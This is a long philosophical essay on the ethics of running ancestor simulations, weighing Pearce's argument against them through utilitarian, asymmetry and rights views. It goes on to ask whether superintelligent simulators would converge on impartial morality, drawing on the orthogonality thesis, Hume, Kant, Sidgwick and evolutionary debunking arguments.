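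Simulators might also be wrong about whether their simulations contain conscious minds. Saad puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at about 60%, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, he gives a 40% chance that humans will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds, and a 60% chance that humans will do so deliberately. Both could happen. He gives a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale, and about a 5% chance of a universal ban. These are personal guesses about our own near future, so they are weak evidence about posthumans, but this kind of mistake would matter at any level of technology. A kind civilisation that wrongly accepted Pearce's view of computers would run ancestor simulations without realising that the people in them could suffer.

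Pearce's ethical argument therefore requires posthumans to know which machines can feel, as well as to care. He assumes for the sake of argument that they have solved the problem of consciousness. That is reasonable for a civilisation with a very long future, but it is a separate assumption from compassion.

### Switching off experience during intense pain

Turchin and colleagues suggest how a simulation could be both accurate and merciful. A benevolent simulator could turn off a person's experience whenever pain rose above some threshold, then restore it afterwards and add a false memory of having suffered. In the meantime the person would be a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Turchin and colleagues spend only a few sentences on the proposal and do not examine whether the simulation would stay accurate.

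Suppose a simulated woman burns her hand on a stove. If functionalists are right, the simulator cannot keep all of her brain's processing and remove only the pain, because the processing is what makes her feel it. To spare her the pain, the simulator would have to replace her detailed brain with a simpler program for a while, then bring the brain back with the right memory. This seems manageable for a burn, because the program only has to pull her hand away, shout, and run cold water for a few minutes.

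Behaviour is harder to predict when pain lasts. People in long labours, dying of cancer or under torture also talk, bargain, pray and make decisions. Whether a prisoner names his friends in the sixth hour of torture depends on who they are, what he has promised them, and how much the pain weighs against those things. A program that predicted this correctly for each prisoner would have to model most of his mind, including something that functions as pain does, and a functionalist would say that such a program was in pain.

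The memory of the pain is also a problem. The burned woman will avoid stoves for years and describe the accident to her children, so the simulator needs to know what the pain would have done to her brain. It could simulate the accident in full once and reuse the result in every later run, so that she suffers once instead of a billion times. But this works only if the runs are identical up to that point, and researchers who test different versions of history need them to differ. The simulator could instead give her a typical memory of a burn, which might be good enough to predict how populations behave, but not what she in particular would say.

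If the simulator got the memory right, the simulated woman's later testimony would match the original woman's, even though she never felt the pain she described. Nobody could detect the change by asking her. But a person in agony now can tell that nobody has switched their experience off. A commenter on *Our Reality*, writing in chronic pain, is as confident of suffering as of being conscious, though that pain was too mild to meet any threshold for intense pain.

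A threshold would also leave much suffering in place, including grief, depression, the dread of an interrogation and the distress of remembering it. The proposal works best for brief, intense pains that change little else. Slavery and the concentration camps, which are high on Pearce's list, lasted years and affected nearly everything their victims did. To spare those people, a simulator would have to replace them with simpler programs for much of their lives, and would lose accuracy in the parts of history where people's behavior is hardest to predict.

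## Whether recreating human history would be wrong

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that simulated people who feel as we do would have the same moral status as anyone else. He imagines an intelligence agency that subjects simulated people with complete brains to simulated torture to see how humans react, which he regards as morally horrific if those people are conscious. He also doubts that they would matter less because their world runs on someone else's computer or lasts only a short time. Anyone who disagrees can ask whether our own simulators, if we had any, could rightly kill five of us to save one of themselves.

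So a simulator could not dismiss the suffering in a simulated Black Death as mere calculation. But most people see nothing wrong with having children, who will certainly suffer and die, and creating a whole history might be permissible for similar reasons.

### What the redescription shows

Bostrom remarks that we see great value in humanity's existence. On HedWeb, Pearce lists atrocities from that same history. He compares the simulator to a sociopath who plans a terrorist attack and calls it an ancestor simulation, and writes that we would lock such a person up instead of giving him a research grant.

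If we judged acts only by their worst parts, we would have to condemn almost any large undertaking. A couple who have a child create someone who will grieve, fall ill and die, but that description leaves out nearly everything that makes people want children. The terrorist is also a poor comparison, because his victims would otherwise have gone on with their lives, while the victims in a simulation would never have existed. That difference may or may not make the simulator's act less wrong, but the comparison works only if it doesn't matter.

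Pearce establishes that recreating history would mean recreating its terrible parts, and that a simulator who replays it accurately would know about them beforehand. To show that recreating history is bad overall, he also needs a claim about how those parts weigh against the rest.

Bostrom's remark doesn't settle the matter either, because people can treasure a cathedral that forced labourers built without wanting anyone to build another the same way. Pearce similarly points out that we care for sick children and try to cure them, but don't set out to create more of them. He also suspects that our conviction that life is worthwhile comes partly from an inherited bias in favour of things as they are. Such a bias could lead people to overrate their lives. But a cheerful temperament also makes life better, since someone disposed to enjoy an ordinary day really does enjoy it.

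### How four moral views weigh the whole

Bostrom's estimate of 100 billion people living fifty years each gives five trillion years of human life. To see how the moral views differ, suppose that everything good in those years adds up to eight trillion units and everything bad to three trillion.

**Total utilitarianism.** Total utilitarians prefer the outcome with the highest total of well-being minus suffering. On these numbers, human history is worth five trillion units more than nothing, so they would rather run it than leave the computer idle. Pearce worries that easy copying would multiply the atrocities. It would also multiply the joys by the same factor, so for a total utilitarian it cannot make a good history bad.

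Harm to a copy may matter less than harm to a unique person. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical copies, one of which dies ten minutes later. They find this less tragic than the death of a unique person. It is harder to believe that suffering, such as a toothache, matters less because someone identical is suffering too.

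Nobody knows whether the true total is positive. For most of history a large share of children died in childhood, and if the simulator made animals conscious, their suffering would count too. A total utilitarian could therefore agree with Pearce just by being more pessimistic about the facts.

On the other hand, counting only pleasure and pain may leave out much of what is good. Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, conscious life has value beyond how pleasant it is, and our history could be better overall than its balance of pleasure and pain suggests.

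**Negative utilitarianism.** A moderate negative utilitarian might count each unit of suffering three times. The bad in our history would then come to nine trillion units, and the total to minus one trillion. In Pearce's strict version, a history with a single headache in it would be worse than no history. The strict objection therefore doesn't depend on atrocities such as Auschwitz, and much the same objection applies to having children. A strict negative utilitarian would accept a simulation containing suffering only if it prevented more suffering than it contained.

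Lyons asks whether people who want to abolish suffering would have to create vast numbers of blissful simulated people, to lower the proportion of lives that contain suffering. A strict negative utilitarian should say no, because adding happy people would not make anyone who suffers better off.

The **procreation asymmetry** is the claim that the misery a person would experience is a reason not to create them, while the happiness they would experience is no reason to create them. Many people find it plausible. They think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live for a few months in agony, but they don't think a childless couple does wrong by not conceiving a happy one.

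Suppose one person in a hundred has had a life so bad that it would have been better never to have lived. A simulator would then have a billion reasons not to run our history, and the happiness of the other 99 billion people would not be a reason to run it.

This reasoning would also rule out having children, because every child has some chance of a miserable life. Some defenders of the asymmetry avoid this result by allowing happy lives to offset miserable ones, while still denying that happy lives are in themselves a reason to create anyone. On this view, a simulator could be permitted to run our history if enough of its people had good lives, but would never have a duty to run it for their sake.

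On the most relevant rights view, some harms to one person are wrong however much other people benefit. A simulator could no more justify recreating slavery by the happiness of everyone who was free than a slaveholder could justify slavery by the cheap sugar it produced.

It is less clear who violates the rights of simulated slaves. Slaveholders inside the simulation buy and whip them, while the simulator only creates a world in which this happens. But a simulator who replays history accurately knows who will be sold and could stop every sale, which seems enough to make the simulator complicit. A simulator who changed the starting conditions would not know who the victims would be, but would still know that a world like ours was likely to have some.

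### The better worlds a simulator could run

Pearce has a stronger argument, which does not depend on negative utilitarianism. Even if simulators, like most humans, think the blessings of history outweigh its horrors, he argues that every simulation they run takes the place of another unless their computing power is literally infinite. They could use the same computer to run as many paradises as possible, so he asks why they would run a mediocre or malignant world like ours.

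Suppose a happy brain takes as much computation to simulate as an unhappy one, and so do its surroundings. The computation for one run of our history could then support five trillion years of life in a better world. If each of those years contained ten units of good and nothing bad, the total would be 50 trillion units. Our history, with its surplus of five trillion, would be worth 45 trillion less.

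Even if our lives were worth four times this estimate, our history would come to 20 trillion units, and choosing it over the better world would still sacrifice 30 trillion. The two would be equal only if our years were, on average, as good as the best years the simulator could provide, which hardly anyone believes. The argument therefore counts against recreating our history even for people who think nearly all human lives are worth living.

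One objection to calling the recreation wrong is that a better world would contain different people. If a simulator had run a paradise instead of our history, we would not have existed to enjoy it. If everyone in the simulation has a life worth living, it is hard to say whom the simulator has wronged. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Yet most people think the choice can still be wrong. If a couple can have either a child with a painful disease or a different child who will be healthy, and nothing else is at stake, they should have the healthy one. Anyone who agrees must accept that it can be wrong to create a worse life than necessary, even if the person who lives it has no complaint.

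Another objection is that the argument assumes simulators ought to produce as much welfare as they can, a standard most people reject for themselves. Few of us think it is wrong to buy a theatre ticket, even though the money could have gone to a hospital. Even on the high estimate of the computation required, a planet-sized computer could run our history about two trillion times in a year. A posthuman who spent the rest of the year simulating paradises might reasonably feel entitled to one run of our history.

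A strict total utilitarian would not accept this excuse, because the 45 trillion units are lost however small a share of the machine's time they represent. But the same view would also rule out using the machine for chess, or for a simulation that was merely very pleasant. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that if our only duty is to maximise happiness, we might have to turn most of the solar system into "hedonium", whatever material generates pleasure most efficiently, and destroy ourselves in the process. They add that most philosophers would reject such a simple form of maximisation.

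The argument also assumes that the simulations compete for resources. Pearce is right that finite computers cannot run everything, but the simulator might not have run a paradise instead. If the simulator would otherwise have left the machine idle, the alternative to our history was no simulation at all, though a moral critic can still say that the simulator should have run a paradise. A paradise might also serve the simulator's purpose poorly. A civilisation that needed to know how nuclear wars start could not find out by simulating people who never fight.

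Despite these limits, it is hard to defend an ancestor simulation as a kindness to its inhabitants, because the simulator could use the same resources to create better lives. A simulator who only wanted to give people good lives would have little reason to choose ours. The main exception would be a simulator who wanted to benefit particular people from the past.

### What creators owe to the people they create

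A simulator might argue that we have no right to complain because we owe our existence to the simulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider this argument in the case of a robot with a human-like mind. Its owner built it for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to keep it running, but now wants to shut it down and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, the owner replies that it should be grateful for the time it has had.

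They compare the owner with Ana and Vijay, a couple whose son lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, the couple decide that they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him, and since they can't easily find anyone else to look after him, they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen. His life was worth living, and it depended on their willingness to pay. Killing him was still terrible, because creating a person does not give anyone the right to dispose of that person.

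The case applies directly to a simulator who ends the run when the simulated civilisation is about to become posthuman, to save the computing power needed to simulate its computers. That simulator would do to billions of people what Ana and Vijay did to their son. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers likewise objects to indiscriminately creating conscious simulated beings and turning them off.

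Schwitzgebel and Garza go further, arguing that we would owe more to such beings than to human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and for much of what they were like. Someone running a simulated world could cause disasters, raise the dead and return to an earlier saved state. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this person would have the obligations of a god, probably including a duty to make sure the inhabitants do not suffer needlessly. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) similarly compares what creators of artificial life may owe their creations with what an owner owes a pet or a parent owes a child.

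MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) questions the comparison with parents. It attributes our special care for children to a deep, hormonal impulse rather than a philosophical principle, and suggests that robots would need expressive faces and four limbs to arouse a similar one. That may well explain how parents feel, but it doesn't show that their duties depend on the feeling, since a father who feels nothing for his daughter still has to feed her.

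People could disagree about what "needlessly" means. A historian could say that the suffering in a simulated plague is needed because the results would be wrong without it. But the plague victims would suffer for somebody else's research, whereas a parent who takes a child for a painful injection does it to benefit the child, or at least a community the child belongs to.

### How a simulator differs from a parent

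Ordinary parents also create people who will suffer, and cannot ask them first. But they do not know what will happen to their child, and they cannot get rid of cancer or war beforehand. They can only bring the child into their own world, where they face many of the same dangers themselves.

A simulator who replays the eighteenth century knows which children will die of smallpox. The simulator could cure them by changing a few lines of data, or could have created a world without smallpox. If posthumans no longer suffer or die, the simulator would also expose other people to harms that nobody in the simulator's own society faces.

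In *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle recalls that the seventeenth-century philosopher Pierre Bayle likened a creator who lets free people ruin each other to a negligent parent. Parents have to give children some freedom so they can learn, but they should not stand by when they know this freedom will get a child killed.

A simulator who took on a parent's duties would therefore have to intervene constantly, and the simulation would soon stop resembling the past. This makes it hard to run an accurate ancestor simulation ethically, because the simulator cannot fully protect the inhabitants while also reproducing what happened to their originals.

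Searle also applies the criteria that American committees use to approve experiments on animals. An experiment should be able to yield new information, teach something that no alternative could teach, produce important knowledge and treat the animals humanely. He thinks ancestor simulations would probably meet only the first of these criteria. Someone fascinated by the American Civil War could visit a simulated Battle of Gettysburg, and even choose to feel pain there, without anyone else feeling a whip or a surgeon's saw.

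His claim that an advanced society would learn nothing important is a guess. Committees also approve some painful experiments on animals when researchers have a strong enough case. But simulated people are people, so the rules for human subjects would fit better. Those rules normally require consent, and nobody can consent to being created.

A simulator might argue that most of the inhabitants would have agreed to be simulated, since most people are glad to be alive. But Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry that creators will be tempted to build human-like minds with a ready-made desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators' benefit. Such minds might never complain, but their contentment would not show that they were treated fairly. This worry applies less to an accurate ancestor simulation, because the simulator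 copies an attachment to life that real people already had.

### The wrong of deception

Pearce also objects that anyone who runs an ancestor simulation presumably knows that its inhabitants are deceived. How serious the deception is depends on which of their beliefs are false. Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute that virtual objects are real objects, so if we live in a simulation, trees, cats and chairs still exist, although they are ultimately digital. On his view, a simulated woman who believes she has a garden and a brother is right about both, at least if the simulator gave her brother a mind.

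People in a simulation could be wrong about a great deal. *Let’s Hope We’re Not Living in a Simulation* discusses a simulation that ends at the edge of the Solar System, where patterns of light imitate the stars. An astronomer there would devote her career to studying things that do not exist. If the simulation began in 1900, nobody in it would have had the great-grandparents they remember hearing about. And if a simulator spared people pain by temporarily replacing them with unconscious programs, their families would unknowingly be comforting those programs.

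Keeping quiet about the simulation may be harmful even when nobody asks. Parents who never tell a child about an adoption withhold something the child could have good reasons to want to know. Simulated people would have even stronger reasons, since their world might end without warning and somebody outside it could cure their diseases.

Bostrom's simulator might edit the brains of people who notice a flaw in the simulation. This is a much more serious wrong than not telling them they are simulated, because it interferes with their ability to find out the truth for themselves. An accurate rerun could hardly avoid some deception, since people who knew they were repeating the past would behave differently.

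Deception alone is unlikely to settle whether recreating human history would be wrong. Most people would probably prefer a long and happy life under fake stars to no life. Deception matters more when it hides the simulators' power to prevent the suffering.

### Which views forbid it and which might require it

The verdicts depend on whether the simulator would otherwise leave the computer idle or simulate a better world. The table assumes that the simulator replays our history accurately and gains nothing else of great importance from it.

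| Moral view | Our history instead of nothing | Our history instead of a far better world |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Required if the good outweighs the bad, otherwise wrong | Wrong |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Wrong | Wrong |
| Asymmetry, if happy lives cannot offset miserable ones | Wrong | Wrong |
| Asymmetry, if they can | Permitted if enough lives are good | Disputed, because different people would exist |
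| Rights that benefits to others cannot override | Wrong if the simulator is complicit | Wrong if the simulator is complicit |

Only total utilitarians could have a duty to simulate our history for the sake of its inhabitants as a whole, and that duty would end once they could run something better. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify ancestor simulations by the value of human life. People who accept the more permissive form of the asymmetry could allow such simulations, but would see nothing wrong with never running one.

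Benefits outside the simulation could change some of these verdicts. Saad suggests that testing something in a simulation could expose participants to less suffering than testing it in the outside world. In that case, even a strict negative utilitarian would prefer the simulated test if one of the two had to happen. But this would justify only the smallest test that answered the question, and few questions would require simulating all 100 billion people.

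A commenter on Searle's essay treats learning and the creation of information as the highest values, and pain as a crucial part of learning. On that view, a simulated universe could be good even with all its suffering. Anyone who holds that view would also have to approve of repeating the slave trade if the results were informative enough.

Someone might also believe that we owe the dead another life, and that the only way to restore them is to let them relive their first one. The people who suffer would then also benefit, so a defender of rights could be more sympathetic. But the simulator cannot ask them beforehand whether they accept the suffering, and some would surely refuse.

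Using volunteers could solve much of the consent problem. Posthumans curious about the past might agree to live as medieval peasants, with their own memories suppressed until they died in the simulation. But an accurate history would need a volunteer for every murdered child as well as for every king, and volunteers who did not remember volunteering could not ask to stop.

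## Whether minds free of false beliefs would share our moral conclusions

Even if recreating human history is wrong, simulators might not realise it, or might not care. Pearce expects superintelligences to get this right partly because he expects them to get nearly everything right. His reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. Superintelligences would hold few false beliefs.
2. Some moral errors rest on false beliefs.
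3. So superintelligences would not make those errors.

Pearce's argument works best for plain mistakes of fact. A judge who burned a woman for killing cattle by magic would have let her go if he had known that magic does not exist. Likewise, a kind simulator who wrongly thought that computers cannot host minds would stop running ancestor simulations on learning the truth. But the judge and the simulator already wanted to spare the innocent. For his argument to apply to simulators who don't, Pearce has to show that indifference to other people's suffering depends on a false belief.

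### Whether superintelligences would hold few false beliefs

Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. According to *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, even philosophers who think reason cannot determine our goals accept this. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips would still need accurate beliefs about metallurgy.

A mind could be free of false beliefs and still not know everything. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that there are too many truths to discover them all, and that an agent's goals help it decide which to look for. A simulator who wanted to know how wars begin might never look into what the soldiers felt. It could then cause their suffering through ignorance, without having any false beliefs.

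False beliefs can also be useful. A seller who sincerely overrates her house may hold out for a better price than one who is bluffing. Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent might gain by changing its goals if others could see them, for instance to make its promises credible. It might also gain by changing its beliefs if those were visible too.

People may also avoid a truth because they expect to lose something by learning it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that this may be why we dislike lectures about giving to charity. A posthuman historian who loved her work might likewise prefer not to find out whether the people in her simulations could feel.

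Pearce himself thinks natural selection has given every human a useful false belief, the sense of being at the centre of the world. If natural selection could favour that belief for millions of years, competition among posthumans might also favour useful false beliefs.

A superintelligence would have good reason to correct any mistake that harmed it. An engineer who is wrong about heat ruins her computer. But a slaveholder who believed that his slaves were content could go on believing it, because the mistake harmed only the slaves. A simulator who was wrong about the inner lives of simulated people would be in the same position, unless the error spoiled the results. So we can be more confident that superintelligences would be right about physics and computing than about the beliefs that matter to Pearce's argument.

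### Jane, Jill and the egocentric illusion

Pearce developed his account of the false belief behind selfishness in a debate on LessWrong, a discussion site about rational thinking. In posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he objects to an introduction to decision theory that used a woman named Jane choosing a hamburger as its model of a rational agent. Pearce calls Jane irrational because she ignores a much stronger preference than her own, the cow's preference not to have its throat slit. He contrasts her with Jill, who doesn't eat the burger because she weighs the preferences of everyone her choice affects by their strength, regardless of whose they are.

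Pearce thinks Jane has made a mistake about the world. Each of us seems, from our own point of view, to be at the centre of the universe. Jane feels her own craving vividly but can grasp the cow's terror only dimly, so she treats her craving as more important.

Pearce calls this the egocentric illusion, the sense that one's own point of view is special. He thinks natural selection favoured it because an impartial creature would have done badly on the African savannah. He says it is also why we might sacrifice a small country rather than lose our own child. But science doesn't privilege any point of view, just as astronomy doesn't put the Earth at the centre of everything. A mind that got rid of its false beliefs would therefore lose this illusion too, and would choose as Jill does.

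Pearce gives a second version of the example, set in a society that keeps slaves. Jane and Jill both want a comfortable life, and both know that their slaves' desire for freedom is stronger. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because they have no means of getting what they want. Pearce asks whether people who call Jane rational have confused rationality with power.

A simulator would have even more power over simulated people than Jane has over her slaves. Pearce excuses an agent from considering suffering too far away for her to affect, but a simulator could not use that excuse, because it controls everything the simulated people experience.

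### Other people and one's future self

Pearce supports his view of Jane with a comparison to saving for old age. Jill could spend all her money now and leave "Pensioner Jill" destitute. She cannot feel the pensioner's wishes any more than she can feel a slave's, but most people would think her foolish to ignore them. Pearce thinks that if distance in time is a poor reason to discount a preference, so is the fact that it belongs to somebody else. He adds that Jill need not believe in objective moral facts to free her slaves, since she doesn't need that belief to leave her savings alone.

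The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it was rational to pursue either one's own good or the good of everyone. He found no argument that could settle what to do when the two conflict, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason. *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book on Sidgwick, describes it as a stand-off between egoism and benevolence. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Sidgwick calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and says he cannot see how to prove that it should not affect what a person ultimately aims at.

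Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit later tried to extend concern for one's own future into concern for others. Nagel's idea was roughly that someone who acts now to prevent a toothache next year already sees the present as one moment among many, and should likewise see herself as one person among many. The standard objection is that prudence benefits the same person who makes the sacrifice. If she saves today, she will enjoy the pension, but if she skips a burger to spare a cow, she will not enjoy the rest of the cow's life.

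Parfit denied that there is any deep fact about where one person ends and another begins. Petersen thinks software minds would illustrate this vividly, since they could copy themselves until nobody could tell whether tomorrow's mind was the same person or a descendant. Posthumans who lived like that might find it strange to ask why they should care about someone else.

But blurred boundaries can also lead to less concern. Jill might decide to spend the money because Pensioner Jill is practically a stranger. And a simulator who regarded a thousand copies of itself as one person could still see a clear difference between those copies and a simulated medieval peasant.

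### How Jane could know every fact and not care

Suppose Jane reads Pearce's posts and agrees with every factual claim in them. She now knows that she is not the centre of the universe and that the cow's preference is stronger than hers. She eats the burger anyway because she cares more about herself, and it is hard to name a false belief she still holds.

The egocentric illusion, as Pearce describes it, combines a belief with a preference. The belief that one's own wishes have special importance in the universe is false, and a superintelligence would presumably drop it. But the preference for satisfying one's own wishes is not a claim about the universe, so no discovery can refute it. For example, a father can pull his own daughter out of a river before he helps a stranger's child without believing that his daughter matters more from every point of view.

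Parfit described a strange preference that involves no false beliefs. He imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares about his future in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt and that he will feel it. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

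Petersen draws on the philosopher Sharon Street to argue that the man's planning would suffer after all. Street calls such a person Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the surgeon. Her plan would also have to succeed against a future self who remembers every detail of it.

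The comparison with prudence fails even if we accept that Hortense is irrational. She has a practical reason to care about her later self, because her later self will one day make her decisions. The cow will never make Jane's decisions, and simulated people will never make their simulator's, so the simulator can ignore them without creating a conflict within its own plans.

Pearce grants that people can define "rational" so that Jane counts as rational, but he sees no reason to prefer that definition to one that requires impartiality. His own definition is just as much a choice, however. If rationality includes impartiality, perfectly rational simulators would give full weight to everyone in the simulation. But we would still not know whether posthumans would be rational in that sense, because they could build planet-sized computers without being impartial.

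He also argues that nobody who fully grasped the cow's terror from the inside could act as Jane does, but that claim is about knowing what pain feels like, not about Jane's beliefs about her place in the universe. Another possibility is that Jane has missed a moral fact, namely that killing the cow is wrong.

### Whether moral facts would change what superintelligences want

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or thinks. If one of those truths is that nobody should recreate the slave trade, a superintelligence that disagreed would hold a false belief. But a superintelligence that knew this truth might still recreate the slave trade.

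| View | Would well-informed minds agree about what is wrong? | Would they act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, if moral beliefs motivate by themselves | Yes, if they investigated | Yes, unless another desire was stronger |
| Realism, if moral beliefs do not motivate by themselves | Yes, if they investigated | Only if they also wanted to do what is right |
| Antirealism, if moral judgements express each mind's own values | Only if they had similar values or ways of reflecting | Yes, unless another desire was stronger |

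Philosophers call the first of these views about motivation "internalism" and the second "externalism". Ordinary experience seems to fit externalism at least some of the time. As Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, people can come to believe they have a duty to give to charity and still not give.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. An Oxford University Press essay summarises his view as implying that learning more about the world should not change our desires, but a reader corrects this in a comment. If you want to drink what you think is a glass of gin and learn that it contains petrol, you stop wanting to drink it. Hume could accept this, because your deeper desire for gin has not changed.

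The same distinction applies to simulators. A simulator who would hate to hurt anybody will lose interest in ancestor simulations on learning that the inhabitants suffer, but one who doesn't mind hurting others will have no reason to stop.

Hume's view supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He allows for minor exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

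Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. A superintelligence might feel some motivation from its moral beliefs but have a stronger desire that overrides it. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. He also suggests that it might have nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, although it is hard to see how anything could plan without something that works like a desire. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, understanding them might require an ability that planning and engineering do not.

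*The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom thinks possible. That would follow if a mind had to learn those truths to become highly intelligent, but Bostrom doubts that it would have to.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, so it doesn't refute Pearce's prediction about which minds will exist. A superintelligence that enjoyed rerunning massacres might be possible even if no civilisation ever produces one. But if the thesis is true, Pearce cannot rely on intelligence alone to prevent such a mind. On HedWeb he says value convergence is more credible if posthuman superintelligences are our biological descendants, as he expects. He also concedes that a "narrow" superintelligence could turn cows and humans into paperclips without any insight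 into what it was doing to them.

### Whether reason alone could lead to morality

Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a rapid growth in intelligence should produce a similar growth in morality, whereas if Hume was right, a superintelligence could have any values. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

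Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his later reply to commentators, warns against expecting superintelligences to agree with us. He notes that one commentator imagined superintelligences that shared the commentator's own philosophical views, and jokes that by the same reasoning they would certainly share his own view of the mind. He thinks it more likely that they would have insights nobody had anticipated. Pearce's posthumans, who agree with Pearce about suffering, are open to the same objection.

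The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended a Kantian view on which trying to act consistently commits a person to morality. Petersen reports Allan Gibbard's reply that a perfectly consistent Caligula could aim to maximise the suffering in the world. Such a Caligula, given a planet-sized computer, might well use it to simulate the worst parts of history.

Petersen's own argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or exists only in a computer simulation. A superintelligence would have to work out what its goal meant by fitting it together with everything else it knew, including why its designers wanted paperclips. It would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of its designers, or between the designers' goals and other people's. So it would try to reconcile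 everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to what ethics is.

If this is right, a posthuman civilisation would have some reason to respect the wishes of the ancestors it was thinking of simulating, since it inherited its goals from them. But many of those ancestors might have liked the idea of living again, and the civilisation would have to reconcile their wishes with those of the people who would suffer.

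Petersen also admits that the argument does not apply to a superintelligence with a simple, exactly specified goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. This figure helps Pearce only if it is the chance that all civilisations turn out ethical, rather than the share of them that do.

Even if superintelligences agreed with one another, they might not abstain from running these simulations either. In a scenario published by Oxford University Press, they try to understand the universe and might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, to which humans might be irrelevant. A purpose that placed knowledge above everything else could require them to rerun history many times.

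Pearce grants that a full-spectrum superintelligence might convert us into utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. That would be unfriendly to humans, but it would leave no computing power to simulate a history like ours.

### Whether evolution discredits only selfishness

Pearce dismisses Jane's preference for herself partly because evolution produced it. But evolution also strongly influenced our other values, including compassion. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this fact to argue against moral realism. She compares forming values under the influence of natural selection to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would then reach Bermuda only by luck.

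A realist could reply that natural selection steered our ancestors towards the moral truth because knowing it helped them survive. Street thinks a better explanation is that certain attitudes helped them have children, whether or not those attitudes were true. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, superintelligences have no independent moral truth to discover, and losing their false beliefs would not by itself make their values converge.

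In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that the evolutionary argument undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is much harder to explain this way, since acting on it would usually have been a disadvantage. Their conclusion would settle Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. It would also supply much of what Pearce's argument needs, because it would make Jane's selfishness a product of evolution and Jill's impartiality a product of reason.

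Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and impartiality* that the evolutionary argument against partiality is self-defeating. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits our conviction that suffering is bad. If we can defend that conviction, the argument against partiality fails. Evolution explains our aversion to pain at least as well as it explains our selfishness, because an animal that did not mind injuries would soon have died of them.

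Kahane's objection is a particular problem for Pearce, whose argument needs both impartiality and the claim that suffering is bad. An impartial simulator who did not think suffering was bad would treat everyone's agony equally, but would not see it as a reason to stop. Pearce's best reply is that we know pain is bad because we feel its badness directly, not because of an evolved intuition. But this reply assumes that people can learn that pain is bad just by feeling it.

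Other philosophers have questioned the special status of benevolence. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that debunking arguments threaten benevolence as well as self-interest. Crisp (2025) finds in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that utilitarian reasons are more stable than egoistic ones, but calls for a more sceptical method that takes account of disagreement among philosophers.

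Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, they have shown only that egoism lacks a justification. A superintelligence could remain selfish without one, just as people still like cake after learning why humans evolved a taste for sugar.

### What moral convergence would require

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would eventually agree on what makes the future good and try to bring it about. Most of them would have to reach the correct view and be motivated to act on it. They would also have to want whatever is best, even if it conflicted with the causes they care about now. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely even under fairly good conditions.

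If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. People might then learn the truth and not care about it, or avoid learning it because they knew it would change them. If antirealism is true, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place must still be near each other after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. So the broad agreement among humans today about health and wealth is weak evidence that posthumans would agree after reflecting for millions of years and redesigning their own minds.

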